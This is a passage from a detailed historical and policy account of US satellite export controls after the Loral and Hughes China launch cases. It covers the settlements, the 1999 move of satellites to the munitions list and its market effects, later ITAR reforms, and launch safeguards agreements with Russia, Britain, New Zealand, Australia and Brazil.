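The companies had to pay the government less than the headline totals suggest. Of the combined $65 million, $23 million was for their own export controls, and Loral, Hughes and Boeing had already spent $6 million of that. Loral paid $2.2 million of its cash penalty within ten days and the rest in seven yearly installments. The U.S. Department of State suspended the part of Loral's penalty meant for export controls, on condition that Loral spend it on improving them and account for the spending every year. Otherwise, Loral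 would owe the government that money at once.

Loral lost more in other ways. Since December 1998, the State Department had not let it export munitions list items to China, which held up Chinasat-8, a satellite China had agreed to buy for $200 million. In the settlement, the department decided not to bar Loral from exporting and promised to stop counting Loral's past conduct against Chinasat-8. But it did not promise an export license, which would still depend on national security and relations with China.

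The Justice Department ended its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes in January 2002 without bringing charges. Violating the arms export law is a crime only if the violation is willful, so prosecutors would have had to prove more than a missing license. Loral claimed good faith in its disclosure, and Hughes could produce government approvals, though invalid ones, for some of its disclosures. Politics had also complicated the Loral case, because President Clinton approved the export of Chinasat-8 in February 1998, during the investigation. According to CRS, a White House memorandum had warned that the Justice Department thought this could seriously harm a prosecution.

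The State Department treated Hughes and Boeing more harshly, saying that "unlike Loral" they had failed to recognize the seriousness of what had happened. One charge was that Hughes had applied in July 1996 for a license to use a Chinese interpreter, Shen Jun, without revealing that his father was a general who helped oversee China's missile and satellite programs. The general, Shen Rongjun, had discussed the joint explanation of the Apstar 2 failure with the head of Hughes's parent company in October 1995.

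At a press briefing in January 2003, a reporter asked what was wrong with answering insurers who had requested an investigation. Richard Boucher, the State Department spokesman, replied that the agreement with China and the license conditions still bound the companies. He also rejected Boeing's defense that it had bought the satellite business only after the events, saying that Boeing, as the owner, had to answer for what the unit had done.

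### Outside officials and public information

The settlements were meant to correct a weakness at the launch sites, where security staff had answered to program managers. Loral had to appoint a special compliance official who had never worked for the company and promised not to work for it afterward. After two years, an employee would take over for another two.

The official was to oversee Loral's regulated dealings with China and the former Soviet states, with access to all relevant staff and records. Loral's managers could not simply overrule the official, who could take a dispute to the company's president, its board or the State Department. Reports were due every sixty days for the first six months and twice a year after that. For four years, the department could audit Loral's sites at short notice. Hughes and Boeing each had to appoint an outsider too, according to the U.S. Department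 of State (2003).

The official had a much stronger position than a guard at Xichang but was not fully independent. Loral chose the official, subject to the department's approval, and could pay the salary out of its suspended penalty. The official also had to cover all of Loral's work with those countries, and so did not replace a monitor in the room when engineers met.

In the agreement, Loral also accepted that helping a foreigner with a military item, American or foreign, can require a license even if all the information is already public. It had told the review's members the opposite in a 1996 briefing. The company accepted too that the rule was clear enough for the government to enforce in both criminal and civil proceedings.

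Loral accepted the rule as part of a settlement, so its agreement does not have the authority of a court decision. Hughes also settled, so no judge ruled on its free-speech argument.

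## The return of satellites to the munitions list, and what it cost

Congress changed the law years before the State Department settled with the companies. On May 20, 1998, about six weeks after the first press reports of the Loral and Hughes investigation, the House voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China and 414 to 7 to keep Americans out of Chinese failure investigations. House and Senate negotiators dropped the export ban that September, according to CRS. They agreed instead to move satellite licensing from the Commerce Department back to the State Department, which undid the transfers of 1992 and 1996.

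President Clinton signed the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 1999 on October 17, 1998, though he "strongly opposed" its transfer of satellite licensing from Commerce to State. His staff reportedly drafted an order that would have kept a role for Commerce, and in December the chairmen of six congressional committees warned him not to violate the law. Under the plan that the State Department sent to Congress in January 1999, the Defense Department could block a satellite license. Commerce could only comment on the license and could not appeal Defense's decision.

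The companies had broken rules about rockets, but the main change concerned satellites. *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (Lamb 2005) attributes this to three disputes that peaked at the same time. One was over how closely to deal with China, another was between the State and Commerce Departments over who should license exports, and the third was between congressional Republicans and a president facing impeachment. One side in each dispute had a reason to oppose satellite exports to China.

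### What the act required

The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* moved every satellite on the Commerce Department's list to the munitions list on March 15, 1999, along with satellite fuel, test equipment, spare parts and the hardware that joins a satellite to a rocket. Licenses that Commerce had already issued and applications it had received stayed under the old rules.

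Most of the act's safeguards for foreign launches had existed in the 1990s as license conditions or Pentagon practice, which officials could apply loosely or not at all. The act made them compulsory. Each exporter needed a technology transfer control plan approved by the Secretary of Defense and a separate plan for protecting encryption, approved by the director of the National Security Agency. The Defense Department had to monitor every part of a launch, from technical meetings to the return of test equipment, and the exporter had to pay the full cost. The exporter had to notify the Pentagon before each meeting with the launch company and certify after the launch that it had done so.

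The act also addressed the shortage of monitors by ordering the Pentagon to recruit and train a permanent monitoring staff and to report to Congress on it every year. By April 1999 a new monitoring division was reportedly hiring 39 engineers and other staff, several times the number the Air Force had once requested without success.

Congress added to these rules in *Public Law 106-65, National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2000, Section 1404*, which required the Defense Department and the exporter to prepare the control plan together. Guards at the launch site did not have to be government employees, but they had to report to the Pentagon's monitor (Smith, 2003, *Space Launch Vehicles*).

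The act set further requirements for China. At least 15 days before any export of missile equipment or technology to China, the President had to certify to Congress that the export would not hurt the American launch industry or measurably improve China's missiles or rockets, even through "any indirect technical benefit." Since 1990, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, the law had barred launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets unless the President reported that a launch was in the national interest. The act now required a written justification for each waiver under thirteen headings, including the number of monitors, their cost and the effect on jobs in every state.

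Congress exempted launches by NATO members and major non-NATO allies from the requirements for plans and monitors. Major non-NATO ally is a legal status that in 1999 covered eight countries, including Japan, Israel and Australia. The exemption did not extend to the munitions list, so a satellite bound for a French rocket still needed a State Department license.

### How a license changed

From 1996, an American company could export a complete communications satellite under a single Commerce Department license, even if some of the satellite's components were military technology. Commerce worked to fixed deadlines and had a procedure for settling disputes between agencies. *Shifts in U.S. Export Controls Force Changes upon Commercial Satellite Manufacturers* (Lihani, 1999) describes the system that replaced this one from the viewpoint of a Washington lawyer advising the industry.

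The State Department's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1999) extended the munitions list to all technical data for launches "without exception," including the form, fit and function data that Commerce had been licensing. Lihani concluded that virtually any discussion between an American customer and a foreign launch company now needed a technical assistance agreement. This is a contract that names the parties and the help they may exchange, and it takes effect only when the State Department approves it.

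Section 124.15 of ITAR set out the new rules for launches. Before applying for a license, an exporter had to discuss its draft control plan with the Defense Department and its draft encryption plan with the National Security Agency. It submitted both drafts with the application and named the officials it had consulted and the Pentagon official with whom it had arranged to pay for monitors. For contracts above certain values, the State Department had to notify Congress, and for China it then had to wait at least 30 days before issuing the license. Once the satellite was in orbit, the exporter had 30 days to certify that it had reported its meetings.

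Section 124.15 also covered the situations where Hughes and Loral had gone wrong. After a failed launch from a foreign country, Americans needed the State Department's express approval to take part in any investigation, whether or not the department had licensed the satellite. The rule applied both to crashes and to satellites that reached the wrong orbit. Pentagon staff had to monitor the whole investigation, and the act made the Secretary of Defense, not the company, responsible for the investigation's control plan. Another paragraph required a license for any technical data sent to insurers, who had pressed for the reviews of 1995 and 1996.

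Getting approval after a crash could take months, while customers and insurers wanted answers at once. Lihani therefore advised companies to apply at least six months before a launch for permission to investigate a possible failure. This was sensible, because the rule made it possible to agree on the limits of an inquiry before a failure had damaged anyone's business.

It is hard to establish how much slower licensing became. The State Department's goal of 90 working days was not a limit. Lihani wrote that processing had "slowed to a crawl" in an office short of money and staff. In June 2001 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the State and Commerce Departments took similar times overall, but that the type of product made a large difference. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* drew on the auditors' figures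 for space components and concluded that Commerce was generally faster. It also noted that officials often held back a satellite's notification to Congress for months until they had answered every question about it, a delay that such figures can miss.

In 2011 the Pentagon approved nearly all the license applications it reviewed for sending satellite parts and related items to 36 friendly countries, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). Of 1,935 applications, it approved 95.7 percent without conditions and another 4 percent with conditions. The remaining 0.3 percent, about six applications, were refused or incomplete.

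### A hundred monitored launches

From October 1999 to the end of 2009, the Pentagon monitored more than 100 launches and knew of no unauthorized transfer of technology during them. The two departments took this as proof that the monitoring worked. This record is better evidence than anything from the 1990s, because the monitors were now engineers with experience of satellites and rockets, and they attended the meetings. But the monitoring agency was reporting on its own work, and it could count only the transfers it noticed. None of these launches took place in China, where the earlier trouble had occurred.

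The departments also misread part of the history. They wrote that no monitors were present for the 1990s violations because the launches were under Commerce's rules. That was true of Apstar 2 but not of Intelsat 708. Moving satellites from one list to another would not have prevented Loral's unlicensed review, but a clear rule about failure investigations, already in place, might have.

Mandatory monitoring was also poorly targeted. The law required the Pentagon to monitor the shipping of a satellite, the return of test equipment and the review of documents it had already approved. In Russia, American companies had to guard a table built to hold a satellite, with a monitor watching, even after the satellite was on its rocket. But the law did not require monitoring when American and Russian engineers discussed how to adapt a Russian engine for a new American rocket. It also did not cover Russian-built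 Soyuz rockets launched from French Guiana, because France belongs to NATO.

The Pentagon could choose to monitor such work, and did so for Taurus II, an American rocket with Russian engines. But it had to pay for this itself, because the law made companies pay only for compulsory monitoring. The two departments asked Congress to let them decide case by case, according to risk, whether to require monitoring, and to charge companies for any they ordered.

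### The end of American launches from China

Four more American satellites flew on Chinese rockets after Congress passed the act, two in December 1998 and two in June 1999, all under earlier approvals. By 2012 no president had approved a waiver for a satellite licensed under the munitions list. China made four commercial launches in 1998, one in 1999 and none in the next three years, according to CRS.

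The new licensing rules were only one of the obstacles to exporting satellites to China. In February 1999, three weeks before the rules took effect, the Clinton administration refused to let Hughes export satellites for a mobile telephone project called APMT because it feared the Chinese army would use them. The old system allowed it to refuse even though the Commerce Department had favored the sale. In September 2001 the United States imposed sanctions on China over missile exports, which also blocked satellite exports. Exporters would still have needed a presidential waiver whichever department issued the license.

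The restrictions also applied to European satellites because they contained American parts. Astrium had built one for Intelsat and Alenia Spazio another for Eutelsat, both for launch in China. Smith cited a report that the companies had the State Department's permission to ship them but still lacked presidential waivers. In August 2001 Intelsat canceled its satellite, giving the delay as one of several reasons, and Eutelsat moved its own to an Ariane rocket.

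American rocket companies did not gain the business that China lost. Their commercial launches fell from 22 in 1998 to 5 in 2002, while commercial launches by countries other than China and the United States rose from 14 to 19. China continued to launch its own satellites, including five in 2002.

### Satellites without American parts

Under ITAR, the owner of a foreign satellite with even one American part on the munitions list needed American permission to send it to another country. A European manufacturer that wanted to sell to China, or to launch there, could avoid this requirement by leaving American parts out.

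The French company Alcatel Space began marketing such a satellite as "ITAR-free" in 2002, and the first one flew on a Chinese rocket on April 12, 2005, according to *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner 2020). Alcatel's share of the world market for commercial satellites rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to more than 20 percent in 2004. That growth came before the new satellite had flown, so the label can have been only part of the attraction.

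A State Department investigation found that the most profitable ITAR-free model, the Spacebus 4000, had contained American parts all along. Several American suppliers had failed to get export licenses, and the department fined one of them, Aeroflex of New York. By 2013 the manufacturer, renamed Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned the ITAR-free line.

Chinese buyers had other suppliers. According to The Space Review, Chinese operators placed more than six orders with European and Israeli companies after 1999. China also developed a large communications satellite, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

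### How much of the lost market share did the rules cause?

American satellite makers lost ground after 1999, but estimates of how much vary widely. Breaking Defense cited one of the largest estimates, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

| Source | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force study of 2007, cited by Hoffner | US share of satellite manufacturing | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
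| The Space Review | US share of commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) |
| Satellite Industry Association, cited by CRS | US share of orders for large communications satellites | 76% (1997) | 45% (2000) |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited by Breaking Defense | US share of space commerce | About 70% | Under 30% (2008) |

The industry association's figures are the most useful for a test because they count orders when customers placed them. American companies won 19 orders in 1997 and 13 in 2000. The percentages imply a world total of about 25 orders in 1997 and 29 in 2000. American orders fell while the market grew, and the telecommunications slump came later, so it cannot explain the drop. The State Department blamed stronger competitors and technical faults in American satellites as well as regulation, according to the Los Angeles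 Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

But in 2001, under the same rules, American companies won 19 of the 22 satellite contracts signed worldwide. With so few orders a year, their share can swing from under half to more than four-fifths without any change in the law, so a single bad year is weak evidence that the rules reduced American sales.

The slump itself hit American companies hard. Iridium and Globalstar, which had launched large fleets of satellites for mobile telephones, went bankrupt, and Teledesic canceled a planned fleet. Commercial launches worldwide fell from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001. The slump could reduce the American share of the market as well as total sales, because the customers that failed had been buying from American manufacturers. Their orders probably also inflated the American share in the Air Force study's baseline of 1996 to 1998, since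 Iridium launched 88 satellites between 1997 and 1999.

Hoffner also objected to that baseline because the usual statistics record a satellite's price in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the sale. Many of the satellites counted for 1996 to 1998 were therefore sold in the early 1990s, when the State Department still licensed most of them, so those years are a poor sample of Commerce's system. But the same delay means that the figures for 2002 to 2005 mostly cover satellites sold after March 1999, the right period for judging the new rules. Those rules were also stricter than the State Department's earlier ones.

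Hoffner's strongest evidence is that the American share recovered while satellites were still on the munitions list. It was returning to its old level by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013. He acknowledged that it might have been higher without the rules. Still, if the rules alone had caused the fall, the share should not have recovered before they changed.

Individual contracts show that American companies did lose some sales because of the rules. Arabsat, an Arab operator, ordered two satellites from Astrium in 2003 instead of from Lockheed Martin, its usual supplier, mainly because it feared that licensing would delay them. The Space Review also attributed orders by Telesat Canada and Intelsat to such fears. American companies did not bid seriously for Koreasat 5, which had both military and civil uses, and executives estimated that the companies had avoided three to six contracts outside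 China.

Together with the Chinese orders, these cases come to between 13 and 16 satellites over about six years. At 22 to 29 orders a year, the world market for that period would have been between 130 and 175. American companies may therefore have lost around a tenth of world orders because of the rules, while their share fell by 20 to 30 points or more. The estimate is crude, because some of those buyers might have gone to Europe anyway and other buyers may have left without giving a reason. But it suggests that the rules caused a substantial part of the loss, probably less than half. Lamb listed other causes that were already at work, including new foreign competitors, unfavorable exchange rates and European governments' support for their own manufacturers.

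Estimates in dollars differ even more. In the Air Force study, 202 companies attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to licensing problems. That was about 1 percent of the American space industry's revenue but 17 percent of its foreign sales. The Aerospace Industries Association put lost satellite revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, more than three times as much per year. The association's members wanted the rules changed, and its figure could easily include sales lost for other reasons. The companies in the Air Force study had the same interest, but the study asked them about losses from licensing.

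Suppliers of parts may have suffered longer than the large manufacturers. In a Commerce Department survey covering 2009 to 2012, 257 respondents, more than a fifth of those who answered the question, said the rules had encouraged foreign companies to design out American parts or avoid buying them. By then the market share of the big satellite makers had largely recovered.

Lamb judged that the lost business was not justified on security grounds, partly because the armed forces were coming to depend on foreign suppliers for some satellite components. In 2012 the Defense and State Departments reached a similar conclusion about ordinary communications satellites. Foreign companies sold equivalent technology, so strict American controls did not keep it from China, and when buyers avoided American parts, Washington knew less about what other countries were building. The departments noted that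 China had made significant advances in space while American sanctions denied it legal access to American technology.

### The partial reversal

The State Department loosened the rules for allies first, introducing faster licensing for NATO members and major non-NATO allies in July 2000. In the next Congress, a House committee voted to return communications satellites to Commerce Department control, except those going to China for launch, but the Armed Services Committee removed the provision and the bill died.

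In its defense act for fiscal 2010, Congress ordered an assessment of the risks of removing satellites from the munitions list, which the State and Defense departments delivered in April 2012. They recommended moving communications satellites without classified components, less capable imaging satellites, and the parts for both to the Commerce Department's list. The defense act for fiscal 2013, which President Obama signed on January 2, 2013, gave the president back the power to decide which satellites belonged on the munitions list.

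The State Department published the new rule in the Federal Register on May 13, 2014, and most of it took effect that November. The department sorted satellites by what they could do rather than who would use them, so it refused to exempt amateur radio satellites as a class. Intelligence satellites, the more powerful imaging satellites and certain spacecraft for human flight stayed on the munitions list even if a private company owned them.

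The 2013 act also kept the bar on China, prohibiting exports of the transferred satellites to China, North Korea and any state that Washington lists as a sponsor of terrorism (Wolf 2014, *Space Export Controls Update*). Commerce's rules normally let a foreign manufacturer re-export a product without an American license if controlled American parts make up less than 25 percent of its value. The departments had proposed removing that allowance for embargoed countries, so that a European satellite with a single specially designed American connector would need a license to go to China, which officials would presume against granting. Wolf, who had been in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department, confirmed in 2016 that no American content, however minor, could go to China. Most buyers of ITAR-free satellites had wanted them for the Chinese market, so the reform did little for them.

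Help with launches and failure investigations stayed on the munitions list. As of April 2023, the State Department's rules still required the two control plans, and monitors at the exporter's expense, for a launch by a country that was not an ally. The Pentagon had not obtained the discretion it requested in 2012. The paragraph on failure investigations also explicitly covered satellites under Commerce's rules, so a company in Hughes's position could no longer treat a Commerce license as permission to help find the fault in a rocket.

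In October 2024 the Commerce Department eased licensing for some spacecraft exports to Australia, Canada and Britain, and the State Department proposed further changes to the munitions list's entries for rockets and spacecraft.

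## Safeguards agreements with other launch countries

The United States did not allow American satellites to launch on Soviet rockets until the Soviet Union broke up. In June 1992 President George H. W. Bush said he would not oppose a Russian launch for Inmarsat, the international maritime satellite organization. According to Smith, the United States and Russia signed a trade agreement on commercial launches in September 1993. Russia first had to promise to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of limits that member countries place on exports of missile technology. The promise settled a dispute over a Russian company's plan to sell rocket engine technology to India.

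The United States continued to use launches as leverage over Russia. The trade agreement limited how many satellites Russia could launch into geostationary orbit, the high orbit that most large communications satellites use. For a time the State Department refused to raise the limit unless Russian organizations stopped helping Iran's missile program. The White House raised the limit to 20 in July 1999 and abolished it in December 2000, just as Russia was withdrawing from a pledge to stop selling conventional arms to Iran.

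### The Baikonur agreement

Martin Marietta built the Inmarsat-3 satellite, which was to fly on a Russian Proton rocket from the Baikonur launch site. Russia ran the launches there, but the site belonged to Kazakhstan, so the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan all signed *Technological Safeguards Associated with the Launch of the INMARSAT-3 Satellite* (1994) on February 14, 1994.

Its rules for guarding the satellite, releasing data and clearing customs largely resembled those in the agreements with China. A Russian or Kazakh navigator could join the flight at the border but could not enter the cargo area.

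The Baikonur agreement also protected the host's rocket, in more detail than the 1988 agreement with China had. Nobody could approach the Proton unescorted without Russia's permission. The United States said its monitoring was not meant to collect Russian technology unconnected with the launch. Russia had to give timely notice of any operation that might bring the two sides' access rules into conflict. A host has less reason to turn monitors away, as a Chinese commander did in 1992, if the agreement protects its own secrets.

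Washington could also suspend an export license on weaker evidence. It only had to determine that someone "may have" broken the agreement or the companies' control plan, whereas the agreement with China had required "clear evidence."

The three governments later extended these terms to other satellites one at a time, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Working paper submitted by the Russian Federation and Ukraine* (2012). In January 1999 they replaced these extensions with a general agreement for Baikonur, and a year later the United States and Russia signed a similar one for launch sites inside Russia.

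### How an American company reviewed Russian failures

International Launch Services (ILS), a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and two Russian companies, sold launches on the Proton rocket. When a Proton failed on July 5, 1999, its Russian maker blamed a faulty weld in the turbopump of a second-stage engine. ILS then appointed specialists from Lockheed Martin, other firms and NASA to review that finding, according to its *ILS Establishes Failure Review Oversight Board for Proton/Raduga Launch* (1999).

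International Launch Services' *ILS Establishes Failure Review Oversight Board for JCSAT-11 Mission* sets out the rules for a later board. Three industry specialists had votes, while representatives of affected customers and insurers attended without a vote. The Russian commission finished its inquiry before briefing the board in Moscow. The board then examined the commission's methods, conclusions and proposed repairs, but it "does not conduct its own investigation." ILS applied to the State Department for authority to hold these discussions.

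In 1996, by contrast, Loral's unlicensed reviewers met Chinese engineers who were still choosing between possible causes. A board that hears a finished explanation has less chance to steer the investigation, though it could still give a strong hint by rejecting it. According to International Launch Services, after a Proton failure destroyed the Centenario satellite, the board accepted the Russian explanation of excessive vibration and a weak joint, relying on tests by the rocket's maker.

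### Sea Launch and Boeing's penalty

Sea Launch brought foreign rocket engineers to the United States. Boeing managed the project and owned 40 percent of it, with Russian, Ukrainian and Norwegian partners. The rocket was a Ukrainian Zenit with a Russian third stage. Staff attached each satellite to its rocket in Long Beach, California, and launched it from a converted oil rig in the Pacific. Boeing therefore had to protect American technology from its own partners, partly on its own premises.

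Boeing told the government in 1998 that it might have given these partners technical information without approval. The State Department suspended its license on July 27, and 40 Russian and Ukrainian engineers had to leave the country. Flight International noted that Boeing lacked adequate procedures but condemned the suspension as a return to outdated, insular policies that would harm American interests.

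Boeing agreed in September to a civil penalty of $10 million, then the largest under the arms export law. *Boeing to Pay $10-Million Sea Launch Fine* (1998), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, cites congressional sources who said that Boeing had shared technical information with the Russian company Energia and the Ukrainian company Yuzhnoye without a State Department representative present. A department official counted 207 license violations but said that none had damaged national security, so the penalty was for losing control of information.

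Boeing paid $7.5 million of its $10 million fine to the government. It had to spend the other $2.5 million on a computerized document system in Long Beach, which would let the State and Defense Departments track sensitive information and see who had received it. Gregson's *Boeing Fined $10M in Sea Launch Probe* (1998) reported that Boeing had three years to do so. On September 30, Boeing announced that work could resume (*State Department Reinstates Sea Launch License*, 1998).

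The treaties came after the work they covered had begun. A trade agreement reproduced by JAXA, Japan's space agency, required the United States and Ukraine to conclude a safeguards agreement before any American satellite flew on a Ukrainian rocket. *Statement Regarding the Agreement Between The United States and Ukraine*, a record in Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith's treaty database, dates the safeguards agreement to September 29, 1999. Sea Launch flew its first commercial mission the following month. The matching agreement with Russia came only in March 2006, after 19 launches, according to Space Daily's *Washington Touts US-Russian Satellite Launch Cooperation* (2006). It took effect in July 2007, according to *Statement Concerning the Agreement with Russia*, from the same database. Until then, safeguards on the Russian side depended mostly on Boeing's license and control plan.

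By May 2014 Sea Launch had completed 31 successful launches and Energia owned most of the company, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian-Ukrainian Rocket Launches European Satellite from Pacific Ocean* (2014). By 2009 the Pentagon had monitored more than a hundred launches without a known leak, including some with Russian partners. This is a better result than in China, but Russia and Ukraine were also easier partners. Their engineers had long experience with large rockets and supplied most of Sea Launch's technology, so they had less to gain from American advice.

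Commercial cooperation with Russia ended because of foreign policy. In March 2021 the State Department adopted a policy of refusing arms export licenses for Russia, with exceptions for commercial launches only until September 1 of that year, according to Akin Gump's *Licenses for Exports to Russia Related to Commercial Space*.

### Controlled and segregated areas

The newer agreements are with allies that want American companies to launch from their territory. The rocket is now usually American as well as the satellite, so the main worry is that the host might learn how to build rockets.

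The UK Government's *Technology Safeguards associated with United States Participation in Space Launches* (2020) contains the agreement that the United Kingdom and the United States concluded on June 16, 2020. It covers any launch from Britain that uses an American rocket or carries an American spacecraft. The agreement creates two kinds of protected area. The British government alone designates the *controlled areas* and decides who may enter them, but Americans can watch and accompany their equipment there at all times. The two governments jointly designate the *segregated areas*, which only people authorized by the US government may enter.

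Everyone on the British side must wear a visible badge. Badges for the segregated areas carry a name and photograph, and only the US government or an authorized American company can issue them. Access depends on authorization, not nationality, since a company's authorized staff may be citizens of any country. The American side must normally tell Britain whom it has cleared for the segregated areas. If Britain has a concern about someone, the two governments consult, but Britain has no veto.

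The US government must approve all transport of American equipment in advance and can send escorts with it. British workers may help unload it only under American supervision. Customs officers receive a list of what each sealed container holds, and the exporter must certify in writing that the container holds nothing unrelated to the launch. Officers can open a container only in circumstances and by procedures that both governments have agreed on. American officials may inspect American equipment at any time and monitor it by closed-circuit television.

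Under the agreement, the American government must forbid its companies to help British participants design, build, repair or operate American rockets and spacecraft unless it has authorized the help. The agreement does not cover American help with foreign rockets, which was the problem in China and is still covered by Section 124.15 of ITAR.

Either government can suspend its licenses if it determines that someone may have broken the agreement or a control plan. The United States must promptly explain its decision, and if it revokes a license, Britain must not obstruct the return of the equipment. Diplomats settle disputes. Either side can end the agreement with a year's notice, but the duties to protect and return American technology continue afterward.

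Britain also accepted conditions on its wider space industry. It must not allow significant money, staff or equipment from countries outside the MTCR, such as China, into the essential parts of its launch sites. If foreign companies play a substantial part in launches on non-American rockets, Britain must get equivalent commitments from those companies' governments, except in European Space Agency programs.

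The New Zealand Government's *Technology Safeguards Associated with United States Participation in Space Launches*, the text of a June 2016 agreement, follows the same plan but differs on several points.

| | New Zealand (2016) | United Kingdom (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Launches covered | American rockets only | American rockets, and American spacecraft on any rocket |
| Separate controlled areas | No | Yes |
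| American inspections | May come without notice | Washington intends to give notice |
| Who may fuel an American rocket | Americans, unless Washington authorizes others | Either side |
| Recovered debris | No study or photographs without agreed procedures | No recording or photographs without agreed procedures |
| Limits on the host's own rockets | No large missile-capable rockets without consulting Washington | No launch income for rocket or drone programs |

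### A failed launch under the British terms

Before an American rocket launches from a British site, the company's control plan must cover emergencies, and British authorities must have set aside a site for storing debris in case the rocket breaks up soon after launch and pieces fall on land and in the sea.

British emergency services would probably reach the crash site first. Britain must let Americans help with the search and must give American government search teams access to the site, unless the two governments agree that operational needs require otherwise. If pieces might have fallen in a third country's territory, Britain and the United States must quickly consult that country's government.

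Searchers then take the pieces to the storage site, which has the same rules as a segregated area, so anyone entering needs an American-issued badge. British searchers must hand over what they find without photographing it. Accident investigators may take photographs they need, normally with an authorized American watching, and must keep them from unauthorized publication. Only Americans, or others the US government authorizes, may take the debris apart or destroy it.

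Each government also agrees to license its companies to supply the information investigators need to find the cause of a rocket failure, as far as national security and foreign policy permit. On the American side, any discussion of the failure still needs a State Department license that covers it. Once the investigators no longer need the debris, it goes back to the United States or to another place that both governments approve.

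These terms would have helped after the Intelsat 708 crash of 1996, when Chinese officials kept Americans off the debris field until late afternoon. The British agreement would require American consent for such an exclusion. But it sets no deadline for access, and toxic propellant could still be a good reason for delay. Britain's duty also applies only to debris identified as American, so a fragment that nobody recognizes could be left where it fell or taken by someone who finds it.

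### What the company has to plan

The exporter's technology transfer control plan sets out how it will follow these terms day to day. The Defense Technology Security Administration's *Technology Transfer Control Plan Guidelines* (2021) describe what this Pentagon office expects in a plan. Companies need not follow the guidelines, but if their license requires a plan, they need the office's approval of it before they export anything. Several guidelines address mistakes that Hughes and Loral made in China.

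The guidelines require training in how to question a foreign partner and prohibit leading questions such as "Have you considered…?" An engineer may ask a more general question, such as "How are you meeting my requirement?" The training must also warn staff not to discuss controlled matters in hotel lobbies, taxis or restaurants. Loral's technology control manager, by contrast, had told the members of the 1996 review that they could ask questions freely.

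Each controlled document needs its own number, and the company must be able to show what it exported, when and to whom. The office can take up to ten business days to review a document that the company wants to release. Raw test results do not need this review, but any analysis of them or conclusion from them does. This distinction is sensible, since Hughes's interpretation of the data was worth more to China than the measurements.

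Every technical meeting needs an American chair with a copy of the license and a list of approved documents. Everyone present must sign a roster listing their nationality and employer, and the company needs a procedure for latecomers. Americans who work for foreign companies count as foreigners. If the license calls for monitoring, the company must request a monitor 40 business days before launch activities, 21 before a meeting abroad, 7 before one in the United States and 5 before a teleconference. Monitors approve the minutes but normally do not review new documents during a meeting, although one did in 1993, when he approved Hughes's slides about the Chinese nose cone.

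The company's security plan for the launch site includes a staffing schedule for guards that covers sudden increases in workload. The plan must explain how often and at what speed someone will review the security video, so that nobody misses an intruder, and what the company will do about a broken seal or a failed camera. A satellite in transit should stay in continuous sight, and the plan must identify any time when it will not. The debris plan covers transport to the wreckage, storage and a contact person.

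After a launch failure, the company must upload everything it exports at the review meetings, even if a monitor approved it on the spot.

The guidelines still leave the company considerable control. A company employee usually chairs the meetings, and the Pentagon can waive monitoring. On projects where the exporter does not pay for monitors, some teleconferences about minor faults, such as a bad solder joint, need no advance notice if they avoid detailed discussion with the foreign customer.

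### Sovereignty and the host's officials

Brazil debated these terms the longest. It signed an agreement with the United States for its Alcântara launch site in 2000, but the Brazilian Congress never approved it. Critics objected to American-controlled areas on Brazilian soil, to containers that Brazilian customs could not freely open, and to a ban on spending launch income on Brazil's own rockets. The two countries signed a revised agreement in 2019, and the Brazilian Congress approved it that year.

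The British agreement also has a spending ban, but Britain may use taxes and fees from launches for any purpose, and may spend other launch income on roads, ports and power supplies serving its launch sites. The ban would have little effect on a government that mostly taxes private launch companies.

Giving the host's own officials access is a harder problem. Police may need to investigate a death in a segregated area, and a safety inspector may have a legal right to enter. The British agreement gives the authorities access under procedures that the two governments work out together. Australia, which signed its agreement on October 26, 2023, set out such procedures in a side arrangement with Washington, *Technology Safeguards Associated with United States Participation in Space Launches from Australia*. It lists 24 kinds of Australian authority, including coroners, firefighters, radiation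 inspectors and the Aboriginal Areas Protection Authority, and allows Australia to add others.

Under the arrangement, Washington intends to write permission for these officials into the export licenses before a launch campaign begins, so that a police officer entering a building would not cause an export violation. In an emergency, officials can enter first. Officials can also tell the Americans to open a sealed container, for example to check for pests, and can open it themselves if the matter is urgent. They should normally have Americans present, give notice where possible and use the least intrusive method. Containers marked as classified stay shut unless the Americans approve in writing or there is an emergency.

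After a crash, Australian authorities may lead the recovery, photograph the debris and keep it until any court case and appeals have ended. They need specific American authorization to test or dismantle it. This is a large concession by the owner, because the wreckage could remain in Australian custody for years. In return, Australian authorities are expected to protect it, give American officials suitable access and use any legal grounds for keeping details out of freedom of information releases. The two governments mostly wrote the arrangement in terms of what they "intend" or "expect," and the main agreement prevails over it in any conflict.

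A host may also want to know what it is helping to launch. New Zealand's agreement entitles it to a written statement of each American spacecraft's function, detailed enough to judge whether the launch fits New Zealand's laws and policies. Under its policy of "full knowledge and concurrence," Australia intends to ask Washington about the purpose and results of each launch from its territory. Neither arrangement lets the host inspect the satellite to verify what it is told.

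### The record with allies, and newer partners

New Zealand has the most experience with the modern terms. Rocket Lab, an American company, has launched dozens of its Electron rockets from the Mahia Peninsula, which shows that a company can run a busy commercial launch site under these rules. This record is weaker evidence that the rules would stop a determined host, because New Zealand is a close intelligence partner of the United States and has little reason to steal its rocket designs.

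Norway signed a safeguards agreement with the United States in January 2025. Canada's foreign ministry has announced the end of "substantive negotiations" on one, according to Law360 Canada's *Canada, U.S. come to terms on Technology Safeguards Agreement for space industry*. That stage comes before signature and approval, which can take a long time. The British agreement was not yet in force when the government presented it to Parliament four months after concluding it, and Brazil's first agreement never took effect.

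### When the United States is the host

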